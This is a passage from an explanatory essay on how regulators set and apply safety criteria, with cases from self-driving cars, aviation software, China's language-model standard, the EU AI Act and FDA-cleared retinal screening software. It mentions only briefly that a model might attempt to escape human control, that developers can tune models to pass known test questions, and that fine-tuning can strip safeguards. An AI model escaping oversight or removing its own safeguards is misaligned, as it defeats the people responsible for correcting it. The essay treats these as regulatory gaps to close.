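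The draft instead describes how a careful and competent driver behaves. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, keeping control of the vehicle, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. An examiner can check these in simulation, on a test track and on the road. Two government agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use to test human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter standard, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

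In practice, the British comparison has become largely a checklist of behaviours. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers, but this may not hold. A driving test for humans can be short because the examiner can assume the learner has many abilities, such as recognising a pedestrian in a carnival costume. A machine might drive faultlessly for an hour and still lack that ability. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the transport secretary to assess the fleet's actual performance every year, but only once the cars are on the road.

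The standard is still a draft. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary correspondence, reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

### Why software gets a process instead of a probability

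Aviation's one-in-a-billion calculation suits parts that break or wear out at known rates. Software doesn't wear out. A programming error causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise, and a backup computer running the same program will fail in the same way. A company can't find the failure rate by testing either, because it can't run the 3 billion flight hours required. The FAA adds that engineers may not be able to identify every state a complex system can enter, let alone test them all.

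For complex systems the FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is evidence that the maker followed a disciplined process to keep errors out. The maker identifies all the requirements the system has to meet, including any that emerge during design. It checks that these requirements are complete and correct, and then that the design meets them. It also verifies that a fault in one part can't spread to the rest. The usual guide for software is DO-178C, from the American standards organisation RTCA.

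The more harm a malfunction could do, the more rigorous this process must be. Software that could bring down the aircraft needs far more scrutiny than software for passenger entertainment. The numerical criterion still applies to the rest of the aircraft, so a maker calculates the probability that pumps, sensors and wiring will fail.

Development assurance works in aviation partly because engineers can often foresee what a malfunction would look like, even when they can't say how likely it is. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. Its software may be very complicated, but it can fail only by giving a false alert, giving misleading information, or no longer making predictions. Engineers can prepare the crew and the other systems for each of these failures. Nobody can write such a short list for a general-purpose language model, which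 may give advice on almost any subject or take actions through other software.

It also helps that an aircraft programmer can write a requirement and check the code against it. A language model's behaviour comes from training on data, so no line of code corresponds to "don't help anyone make a nerve agent". A developer can carefully document a model's training and testing and still not know whether it meets that requirement.

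The long record of safe flying is a reason to trust aviation's process, but process criteria for frontier AI don't yet have a comparable record. A regulator that accepts such criteria is relying mostly on the judgment that careful developers make fewer dangerous mistakes, which is plausible but doesn't establish how safe their models are.

### China's percentages for language models

China has nevertheless set numerical pass marks for language models. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology provides an English version in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" means the standard is recommended, so it is formally voluntary, but according to its introduction, it supports the filing and registration of AI services.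 The company Tech Jacks Solutions says regulators refer to such specifications when they enforce AI rules. A standards seller still listed the standard as valid in March 2026 (*GB/T 45654-2025*).

The standard divides vague ideas, such as "illegal and unhealthy information", into 31 risks. Eight are violations of what it calls socialist core values, such as inciting subversion of the state and promoting terrorism or obscenity. Nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical information.

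Testers then need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the rest, and must update it monthly. They also need two banks of at least 500 questions each to check when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains legitimate questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity and gender, so that a model can't pass by avoiding every sensitive topic.

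| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Generated answers contain none of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% in each check |
| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers legitimate questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data contain no illegal or unhealthy information, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% |
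| The same, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% |

A company knows in advance what it has to achieve, and two assessors with the same questions should reach similar results. The scores also reveal common failures, so a model that gives a discriminatory answer to every third provocative question will fail. A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to make the scores fairly precise. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88% has only about a 3% chance of scoring at least 90%, and a model whose true rate is 89% has about a one in six chance.

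The overall score can still hide a serious weakness. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5%. If it failed every question on three risks of that size, it could still score 92.5%. The score also counts every failure equally, so an insulting remark about an occupation lowers it as much as an incitement to violence. A separate pass mark for each risk would stop a high overall score from hiding a weakness in one of them, and a stricter mark for the worst risks would partly correct the equal weighting.

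Even a perfect score would not rule out rare failures. By the rule of three, 1,000 acceptable answers show with 95% confidence only that the unsafe rate on similar questions is below about 0.3%. A service that received a million such questions a day could therefore give up to 3,000 unsafe answers. The actual number would probably be lower because ordinary users ask fewer provocative questions than testers do, though attackers would raise it.

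Developers can also learn to pass the test. The standard suggests that they build a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model, and test again. This is a sensible way to remove known faults. But if the assessor later uses the same or very similar questions, a high score may show only that the developer has fixed the model's answers to those questions.

The choice of risks matters at least as much as the pass marks. None of the standard's 31 risks explicitly covers help with building a biological weapon or a model's attempts to escape human control, though broad headings such as "endangering national security" might cover some cases. A company could therefore score 100% without anyone having tested for the harms that most concern legislators in California or Brussels. CSET also doubts how far China can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese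 developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

For some duties the standard sets no percentage. It requires developers to make answers more accurate and more useful, but the assessor only checks that the developer has technical measures for this. The same model must therefore meet a process criterion for these duties and a 90% pass mark for others.

### Duties that nobody can yet measure

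Researchers have also tried to score models against Western rules. *AgenticEval* (2025) gives models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro percentage safety scores under three frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk. These scores can help compare models, but they can't establish compliance with the AI Act, because the Act doesn't specify a percentage that a model must reach.

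Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at the EU's AI Office, consider this a general problem with the Act. In *MARLA*, they argue that researchers have produced many metrics for bias, robustness, accuracy and explainability, but there is no consensus on what score counts as compliance in a given context. An engineer asked to assess robustness will pick a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer will think about obligations and the state of the art, and neither can easily tell whether the other's answer is adequate.

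Buscemi and colleagues propose relying on expert judgment for now and recording it. Assessors would write down how they translated a duty into a test, what they found and how they decided whether the result was good enough. Regulators could then compare many such decisions, and harmonised standards could eventually draw on them. Buscemi and colleagues don't recommend thresholds because they fear fixing the wrong ones too early. They admit that this leaves assessors with the hardest step, turning a legal concept into a metric or procedure.

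Regulators may keep records without learning from them. Buscemi and colleagues cite a review of a decade of regulatory sandboxes in finance, where companies try out products under supervision. The review found limited evidence that the benefits to companies had led to better regulation. They conclude that assessors need to set objectives beforehand, keep negative results and report in comparable formats. Otherwise, later assessors may learn very little from the expert judgments made in earlier cases.

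Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that AI systems are becoming too large and change too quickly for people to assess by hand, so algorithms, rather than experts, will have to assess them continuously. In their design, one program, the "Inspector", looks for breaches and another, the "Mechanic", repairs them. The Inspector would need complete, current and verifiable information about the system, but verifying information from outside suppliers is an open research problem. It would also have to identify the faulty component and the provision it breaches, because an overall compliance score wouldn't give the Mechanic enough information to make a repair.

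Marino and Lane are probably right that machines will have to do much of the checking. An algorithm can readily detect missing logs, or a dataset with too many errors once somebody has decided how many are too many, but it can't make that decision. To test whether an Inspector is accurate, researchers need examples already labelled as compliant or non-compliant. For a duty such as "appropriate robustness", labelling those examples requires the criterion that is missing.

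Aviation regulators have two other ways to deal with missing measurements. One is to stop asking for a probability. The FAA could not define suitable evacuation scenarios for calculating how often emergency slides and lights would fail when needed, so it requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. An AI regulator that can't measure the remaining risk of a model's weights being stolen could similarly require a named safeguard, such as keeping the weights on isolated computers.

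The other way is to add a safety margin. When a maker can't validate an important assumption, the FAA expects it to make the analysis or the design more conservative. The maker may later use data from service to relax the resulting restrictions. On the same principle, a developer that can't tell whether a safeguard stops 90% or 99.9% of attacks would have to assume 90% and add further protections.

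Service data could soon justify relaxing the protections against frequent, visible failures, but they would be much less useful for rare catastrophes. If twenty frontier models each ran for a year without a catastrophe, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 15% on the chance of one per model per year, and even that assumes the models' failures are independent.

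## Issuing general guidance

A regulator that has chosen a criterion must then tell companies what it is. Amending a regulation is slow, so regulators often publish guidance instead. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit is guidance of this kind, so an aircraft maker is formally allowed to ignore the number and show in some other way that its design is safe.

### How a regulator writes guidance

General guidance often starts with questions that many companies ask. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office based its list of answers about general-purpose models on questions people had raised in webinars and consultations. In an internal order, the FAA (2015) lists general misunderstanding of a regulation as one reason to write an "advisory circular". It also tells staff not to write one for every new regulation, and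 to clear up any public questions about a draft regulation in the regulation itself.

The drafter has to explain the duty without changing it. FAA lawyers review new circulars and train the people who write them so that no circular creates a requirement by accident. A drafter can also change a regulation by softening its "must" to "should."

The FAA isn't legally required to consult the public on a circular, but it generally does, allowing at least 30 days for comments. Consultation can change guidance substantially. In spring 2025 the Commission spent a month consulting on which AI models count as general-purpose. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick, gives the draft threshold as 10^22 training operations. The Commission then raised it tenfold. It had based the lower figure partly on models that universities and non-profits trained purely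 for research, and it decided these weren't representative of the models the Act should cover.

Examples often help companies more than definitions do, because a company can compare its product with them. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes two of the examples, both about recruitment software. Software that writes a job description from qualifications a person has chosen could be exempt, but software that generates the required qualifications would be high-risk.

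Revising guidance is the step regulators most easily neglect. The FAA makes managers responsible for keeping circulars current, yet it didn't replace its June 1988 circular on system safety until August 2024.

### What three kinds of guidance offer a company

An advisory circular describes a method that the FAA will accept. *AC 23.2010-1* uses the standard wording, "an acceptable means, but not the only means", and adds that a company choosing this method must follow all its important aspects. A company that adopts the one-in-a-billion limit must therefore also study whether failures are independent, or else justify its own method as a whole.

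The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues guidance on medical devices, many of which it must clear or approve before sale. A typical document describes the tests and information that FDA reviewers expect in an application. The FDA labels these documents as nonbinding recommendations, and a company may propose another approach that satisfies the law. But reviewers will probably ask about anything in the guidance that the company's application leaves out.

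The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) address the earlier question of whether the duties for these models apply to a company at all. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently. The Commission decided that it couldn't list all those tasks, so it chose a proxy that companies can calculate. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

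The number corresponds roughly to a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word. A billion-parameter model would therefore reach 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens:

*6 × 10⁹ parameters × 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens ≈ 10²³ operations*

The Commission calls the criterion "indicative", and its examples show why a company can't stop at the arithmetic:

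| What the model does | Training operations | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on a broad range of it | 10^24 | Probably |
| Generates text, but can't do a wide range of tasks competently | 10^22 | No |
| Transcribes speech and does little else | 10^24 | No, although it meets the criterion |
| Models the weather and does little else | 10^24 | No |

A model below the threshold can also count if it is exceptionally versatile.

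Companies that modify somebody else's model may become providers too. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the indicative criterion is a modification using more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^24 operations, the modifier becomes a provider above 2 × 10^24. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure and the model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25. Most fine-tuning uses far less, so thousands of small companies are spared from becoming providers. But a modification that uses little compute can still remove a model's safeguards, so compute is a poor measure of that danger.

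The EU AI Act itself contains the presumption that a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk. A provider can contest this but has to supply the evidence. The European Commission won't exempt a model because of its safeguards, since in the Commission's view the risk still exists and the provider still has to manage it.

As technology changes, the Commission can alter the 10^23 threshold by revising its guidelines, but changing the 10^25 threshold requires a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

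Providers don't have to accept the guidelines, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a company that reads the Act differently could face an investigation even if its reading is correct.

### Why companies follow optional guidance

*Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) examines how optional guidance really is. It draws on a study that Parrillo, a Yale law professor, conducted for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures. He interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017. About half worked in industry, a quarter in government agencies and a fifth in non-profits and unions. The interviews covered eight areas of regulation, including medicines, aviation, banking and the environment.

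Parrillo found interviewees by starting with well-connected people and asking them for more names. This is a good way to find people who know how an agency behaves in practice, not just its official wording. It can't show what share of companies feel pressure, because the interviewees weren't a random sample and nearly half were experts on either the FDA or the Environmental Protection Agency.

He found that several incentives often put companies under overwhelming pressure to follow guidance. A company that needs approval before it can sell is reluctant to get into an argument that delays its product. A company that deals with the same officials every year wants to stay on good terms with them. Some of a company's own employees, such as compliance staff, may also want to follow the guidance.

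Enforcement is the remaining incentive. Parrillo divides it into four parts, which can be combined like this:

*expected cost of departing = chance of detection × (cost of the proceeding + chance of losing × penalty)*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company that uses its own method instead of following the guidance has a 20% chance of being detected. If detected, it faces a proceeding that costs it $5 million, with a 30% chance of losing and paying a $20 million penalty. The expected cost of using its own method is 0.2 × ($5 million + 0.3 × $20 million), or $2.2 million. If the method would save $1 million, the company will follow the guidance, even though it would probably win the case. Almost half of the expected cost comes from the proceeding, which the company pays for whether it wins or loses.

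The pressure isn't universal. Parrillo found, for example, that incentives were weak in consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and in workplace safety outside large firms. Frontier developers in Europe are in between, because they don't need approval to release a model but deal with their regulator repeatedly. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) reports that the AI Office chairs a taskforce for the 29 companies that had signed the EU code.

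### Rule-making without the safeguards

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before it can bind anyone. Guidance is exempt because it is supposedly not binding. But if companies have to follow it anyway, an agency can skip these steps by calling a rule guidance. Robert Anthony, a law professor, made this objection in an influential 1992 article and believed agencies often did this deliberately.

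Guidance can also extend a statute beyond its wording. The AI Act's definition of a deepfake covers content that resembles "existing" people, objects, places or events. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's July 2026 guidelines extend this to realistic things that "could exist". A company might therefore have to label a realistic video of a fictional politician. This is hard to reconcile with the word "existing", though it may be sensible policy because such a video can also mislead voters.

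Parrillo accepts much of the objection but rejects the accusation of bad faith. He argues that legislatures create most of the pressure by requiring approvals or setting heavy penalties. Companies also ask for consistency, because each wants to know that officials won't treat a competitor more leniently. ACUS's *Agency guidance first draft recommendation* similarly argues that guidance makes decisions more predictable, protects companies against unequal treatment, and helps those that can't afford a lawyer interpret the regulations.

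Parrillo favours "principled flexibility" as a remedy for rigid guidance. When an agency lets one company depart from guidance, it should explain why and allow the same for others in the same position. For instance, if an AI regulator accepted a new way of testing a safeguard, it would publish its reasons and let other developers with similar models use the same method. This would prevent favouritism and let exceptions gradually improve the guidance.

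Considering an alternative to the guidance takes a lot of work. Somebody has to evaluate the alternative, a senior official may have to approve it, and the agency has to record its decision where others can find it. An overworked official will find it easier to refuse, so a regulator that promises flexibility needs staff who have time to consider alternatives.

Allowing exceptions to guidance also doesn't replace public participation in writing it. Consulting on drafts helps, but a court may never review the guidance, because a company waiting for approval has good reason not to sue the agency that will decide. A lawyer for device makers told Parrillo that the FDA now carefully avoids mandatory language, so a challenger would have to prove that officials apply the guidance inflexibly, which is a difficult question of fact.

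Anthony and Parrillo were mostly concerned with guidance that is too strict on companies. Companies have little reason to object to guidance that is too lenient, and the people at risk may never read it.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire broke out in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London. It spread to the outside of the building and up the cladding that contractors had added during a recent refurbishment, and 72 people died.

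The law's performance obligation was that external walls "adequately resist" the spread of fire, given the building's height, use and position. The government's Approved Document B offered ways to meet it. Following the document counted in a builder's favour but didn't guarantee compliance.

Under the document, builders had two main options for a building over 18 metres tall. They could test a complete wall system in a large-scale fire test, or choose materials with certain fire ratings. The outer surface could be "Class 0", a British rating based on small-scale tests of how flame spreads across a material's surface and how much heat the material gives off.

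The panels on Grenfell Tower had a polyethylene core between two thin sheets of aluminium. Such a panel can do well in a small surface test because the flame meets metal, but in a large fire the heat can expose the plastic, which burns fiercely. The duty covered the whole wall of a tall building, while Class 0 measured only how a surface performed in small tests.

Product certificates made this worse. The British Board of Agrément, a private certification body, issued a certificate in 2008 that presented the panel as having a Class 0 surface. Arconic, the panel's manufacturer, didn't disclose to the certifier its test results showing that the panel performed much worse when bent into the box-like "cassettes" later used on the tower. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had passed a large wall test using fire-resisting boards that it left out of its marketing.

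The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, blamed both the companies and the state. It found that manufacturers had misled the market and that certifiers had failed to scrutinise their claims. Officials had seen this kind of panel burn violently in a test in 2001, and a coroner had asked for clearer guidance in 2013, after an earlier fatal fire in a London tower block. By 2016 the officials' department was well aware of the danger but had not acted on it.

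The professionals on the project did no better. The architect, the main contractor and the cladding company each relied on others to make sure the wall was safe. The fire engineers wrote that the refurbishment would not worsen the spread of fire over the walls, but that they would confirm this in a later report. They never confirmed it, but the local authority's building inspectors still approved the work.

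Better guidance alone might not have prevented the disaster. The builders hadn't properly followed the existing guidance, because they used combustible insulation that didn't meet its recommendation for tall buildings. Celotex had also manipulated the more realistic test. Still, a clear recommendation against plastic-cored panels would have given every architect and inspector a simple reason to reject them.

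The UK government banned combustible materials in the external walls of new tall residential buildings in 2018, replacing part of the performance obligation with a prescriptive rule. It later accepted all the Inquiry's findings in its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report government response*. The Inquiry had also recommended a review of Approved Document B. The government's *Progress report May 2026* still listed that recommendation as "in progress", almost nine years after the fire.

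A regulator can look for the same warning signs in other industries. One is that companies cite the guidance as if it were the law. For example, they ask whether a product is rated Class 0 but not whether the wall resists fire. An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it cites a 95% refusal rate as proof that nobody can misuse its model.

Another sign is a test class that predates the products it is used to rate. For example, questions written for a chatbot may reveal little about an agent that can run software and spend money. A regulator should withdraw or restrict such a test as soon as it learns of the mismatch, even if the replacement isn't ready.

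The most serious warning sign is that every participant can produce a certificate, but nobody can explain why the finished product achieves the required result. A regulator can guard against this by requiring one named person to explain this for the whole product and to list what the certificates do not cover.

### When to publish and when to wait

Early guidance makes most sense when many companies have the same question and can't start complying until they know the answer. The clearest example is whether a law applies to them. The Commission published its guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, only 15 days before the duties began, and adopted its transparency guidelines 13 days before most of the transparency duties applied. Companies that had to redesign a product would have needed to start earlier, without knowing the Commission's interpretation.

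Guidance is also worth publishing early if mistakes are easy to correct, as they are with reporting formats. Naming specific safeguards early is riskier, because companies will build their systems around them and then resist a change. ACUS's *Agency guidance second draft recommendation* notes that guidance is generally better suited to uncertainty than formal regulation is. But this is only an advantage if the regulator revises the guidance, and the FAA's 36-year-old circular and Approved Document B are reasons to doubt that it will. A review date in the text would help, as would a commitment to reconsider the guidance after a serious accident.

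A regulator should be more willing to wait before issuing general guidance when only a few companies are affected, their products differ and nobody has a reliable test, as with the question of whether one developer's safeguards against biological misuse are adequate. Guidance published too soon could make the first developer's methods a minimum for all developers, or give them an excuse to do no more. The regulator would learn more by deciding a few cases on detailed evidence and then publishing the reasoning that applies to others.

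While a regulator waits to issue guidance, companies have to guess what the obligation requires, and some will guess in their own favour. If the harm could be severe, the regulator can publish what it already knows to be inadequate. In 2001, for example, the British government could have warned builders about a wall panel it had seen burn, even without knowing everything that makes a wall safe.

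## Ruling on a single case

Guidance has to suit many companies, so it rarely fits a product that only one of them makes. That company can ask the regulator for a ruling on its product alone. The regulator must then find out how the product works and decide whether the existing rules cover it. If the rules don't fit, the regulator must check whether the law lets it waive or replace them. It also has to decide how much evidence to demand and whether competitors may rely on the ruling.

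### Can software be the driver?

In November 2015, Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, how its standards applied to a self-driving car without a steering wheel or pedals. Carmakers in the United States certify their own cars and NHTSA tests for compliance afterwards, so Google didn't need approval, but it did need to know what the standards required before it could certify the car. The regulations define the driver as the occupant sitting "immediately behind the steering control system", and Google's car had no such seat.

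Google suggested three ways to read the word "driver". NHTSA could ignore the word because the car had no human driver, treat the software as the driver, or treat whoever sat in the front left seat as the driver, even though that person couldn't steer. NHTSA chose the software in its February 2016 reply, on the grounds that the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving" (NHTSA, 2016).

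This settled little by itself, although Fortune (2016) called it a major step towards approval for self-driving cars. For each standard, NHTSA still had to ask whether software could meet a requirement written for a person, and whether an inspector could check that it did.

| What the standard requires | What NHTSA accepted | What still stood in Google's way |
|---|---|---|
| A label with tyre information on the driver's side | The left side will do, by custom | Nothing |
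| A press on the brake before the car leaves "park" | The press needn't come from a foot | NHTSA needed to know how the software applies the brake, and had no test for it |
| A view behind the car for the driver | The software may receive the view | NHTSA had no test of whether sensors inform software as well as mirrors inform a person |
| A brake that the driver works by foot | The software is the driver | The software has no foot |

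Google argued that its software could stop the car as well as the standard demanded. NHTSA replied that only an amendment could remove the requirement for a foot control. An interpretation, like guidance, can't change what a regulation plainly requires, even if officials think the change would be good policy.

The lack of tests was just as serious. NHTSA had decided whom the rear-visibility requirement referred to, but it had no criterion or test for whether software met it, so it refused to treat the car as compliant. It also limited its interpretations to the facts in Google's letter and reserved the right to change those interpretations if new facts emerged. A rival with a slightly different car could learn how NHTSA reasoned but couldn't safely rely on the result.

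### Waiving a rule that doesn't fit

NHTSA advised Google to apply for exemptions while the agency considered new rules. Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car company, initially certified that its own vehicle, which also lacks manual controls, met the federal standards. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating whether it did. Just Auto reports that NHTSA effectively closed the investigation in 2025 by granting Zoox an exemption. In return, Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met all the federal standards.

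That exemption covered demonstrations. To charge for rides, Zoox needed a broader one, which the law allows on any of four grounds. Zoox applied under the one for vehicles that the standards would keep off the market even though they are at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest. NHTSA (2026) published the application in March 2026 and took comments until 10 April. It granted the exemption on 30 July.

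The NHTSA decision exempts Zoox from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes. The law firm Baker Donelson describes it as the first commercial exemption for a self-driving passenger vehicle without manual controls. Zoox may put up to 2,500 vehicles a year on the road (Tolomia, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*).

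A comparison of overall safety lets a strength in one respect make up for a weakness in another. This suits an unusual design, but the regulator must decide how to weigh, for example, a lower chance of crashing against weaker protection in a crash. Checking the design against each standard separately avoids that judgment.

NHTSA also changed how it sets conditions. It used to attach either no conditions or one fixed set for the life of the exempted vehicles. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), fixed conditions proved impractical for self-driving software, which may start in a small area at low speed and later do much more. Zoox will instead operate under "operational authorizations", which NHTSA can widen as the software improves or alter when a safety problem appears.

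When an aircraft has a feature that the FAA did not anticipate in its rules, the agency can write "special conditions", which are extra safety requirements for that design. An exemption, by contrast, removes a requirement that doesn't fit the product.

NHTSA is now slowly updating its general rules for cars that only software can drive. In its letter to Google, it had wondered whether such cars need windscreen wipers, and in March 2026 it proposed exempting them from the wiper standard. In June it proposed dropping the requirement for hand and foot brake controls in these cars (Vimal, 2026, *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles*). It had told Google more than ten years earlier that the brake standard needed an amendment. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes updating its standards.

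### A pass mark for one medical device

The Google letter could not settle the matter because the necessary tests did not exist. The FDA faced the same gap when IDx, an Iowa company, developed IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The software gives its result in an ordinary doctor's office without a specialist looking at the images, and the FDA had never authorised a diagnostic AI system that worked on its own.

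IDx applied to the FDA in January 2018 through De Novo, a route for devices with no earlier equivalent. The FDA authorised the device three months later. The decision was quick partly because IDx had consulted the FDA on the trial's design and pass marks beforehand, so both sides knew what results were needed before IDx applied.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the trial, which IDx paid for. It worked like this:

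1. An outside firm locked the software and kept IDx from accessing it until the data were final.
2. Ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no known eye disease from it. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training.
3. Professional photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same people's eyes. Three expert readers graded these by majority vote without seeing the software's answers.
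4. The statisticians compared the software's answers with the experts' for the 819 people who had both.

The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. "The disease" here means damage serious enough to need more than a yearly check.

| | People | Software was right | Observed rate | Target | Rate the trial had to rule out |
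|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present (sensitivity) | 198 | 173 | 87.4% | 85% | 75% |
| Disease absent (specificity) | 621 | 556 | 89.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

The clinics had deliberately recruited extra people with high blood sugar to find enough cases. The main analysis adjusted specificity for this, and the rates were 87.2% and 90.7%.

Both results exceeded their targets, but the statistical test used the lower figures in the last column. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial therefore gave strong evidence that the software catches more than 75% of cases, but not that it catches more than 85%. If 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, software that catches 75% of cases misses 50 of them, while software that catches 85% misses 30.

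With an observed sensitivity of 87.2%, IDx would have needed nearly 900 diseased patients, over four times as many as it had, to bring the lower end of the interval up to 85% and prove the higher figure. Abràmoff and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds reflected expected enrolment as well as regulatory requirements, so the pass mark depended partly on how large a trial was thought practical.

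The details of the software's errors make the decision easier to defend. The software missed 25 people with the disease, but only one of them had a form that the experts who read the photographs classed as sight-threatening. In earlier studies, eye doctors examining patients directly caught 33% to 73% of cases by the same grading scale, though comparisons across studies are rough.

The analysis left out 73 people who had completed the procedures. Forty had no complete expert grading, and the software had rejected the images of the other 33. Even if the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, and the trial would still have ruled out a sensitivity of 75%. The FDA dealt with rejected images through the instructions, which tell doctors to retest or refer any patient who gets no result.

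An almost identical version of the software had caught 97% of cases on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to 87% mainly to harder conditions. For example, novices took the photographs, and the reference standard drew on better images than the software received. A regulator that relied on the laboratory score would have expected the software to miss 3% of cases, but it missed about 13%.

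### Approval by comparison

The FDA's decision also created a new class of device, with "special controls" that every later product in the class must satisfy. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a medical software firm's copy of the decision, gives the full list. Makers must, among other things:

- test the device under the conditions in which people will use it, and give confidence intervals for every result;
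- measure how much the results vary with the user and the camera;
- provide a training programme and test whether it works;
- write a protocol for judging which later changes could affect safety;
- warn that the device screens only for the diseases it covers.

The controls set no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The 85% and 82.5% targets applied only to IDx's trial, so a later company has to measure its error rates, but the controls don't specify how low they must be.

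Comparison with an existing device supplies the missing performance level. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains that later devices of the same type can use the FDA's 510(k) route, with IDx-DR as the "predicate". The maker has to show that its device is as safe and effective as the predicate, which is usually easier than proving a new kind of device. AEYE Health obtained clearance for a rival product in November 2022 under the same special controls, according to Innolitics.

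Each comparison allows small differences, and these can add up. Suppose, as an invented example, that a regulator accepts any device whose sensitivity is at most three percentage points below its predicate's. If the original device catches 87.2% of cases, its first successor could catch 84.2%, the next 81.2%, and the fifth 72.2%. IDx's trial had to show that sensitivity was above 75%, so the fifth successor would fall short of that standard even though every device passed its comparison. A regulator can prevent this by comparing every device with the original trial's results or by setting a fixed minimum.

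Technical changes can also make the original evidence less relevant. The successor system in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* uses a cheaper, handheld camera that takes one image of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and covering a smaller area of the retina. IDx's trial provides little evidence of how well the new system works with this camera. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, therefore ran a new trial at eight clinics in 2023, again with FDA input on the design. AEYE also collected new evidence. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), co-written by AEYE employees, reports three studies with over 1,200 patients.

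Not every device in the chain has had a new trial. Innolitics describes the test of one updated version of IDx-DR as a retrospective study on an existing dataset. Such a test can reasonably check whether an update has made the software worse on the same images. It can't detect changes in clinics, cameras or patients since the images were collected, and a developer that reuses the same data for every update may gradually fit its software to that data.

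These examples show how drift can happen, but they don't show that the retinal devices have become less accurate. New trials of the devices were feasible because the disease is common and experts can establish who has it. A developer comparing the catastrophic risk of two frontier models has no comparable trial, so the EU code's provision for "similarly safe" models is more vulnerable to drift.

### Promises not to enforce, and questions of status

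A regulator can also leave the legal question open and promise not to act. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and bonds, used to do this for people who wanted to resell unregistered securities. The resale was illegal if the seller was an "underwriter", meaning someone who had bought the securities "with a view to" distributing them. This test depended on the seller's intentions, which are hard to prove. As ACUS recounts, the SEC reviewed the facts of a planned sale and, if satisfied, issued a "no-action letter" promising not to enforce the law against it.

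A regulator can issue a no-action letter quickly because it doesn't have to commit itself to an interpretation. This also limits the letter's value. The promise not to take enforcement action covers only the transaction the applicant described, and the sale may still be illegal.

Some companies ask only whether a set of duties applies to them. In South Korea, a company that is unsure can ask the science minister to confirm whether its system is "high-impact" and so subject to extra duties. The EU instead presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk, and the provider has to rebut that presumption.

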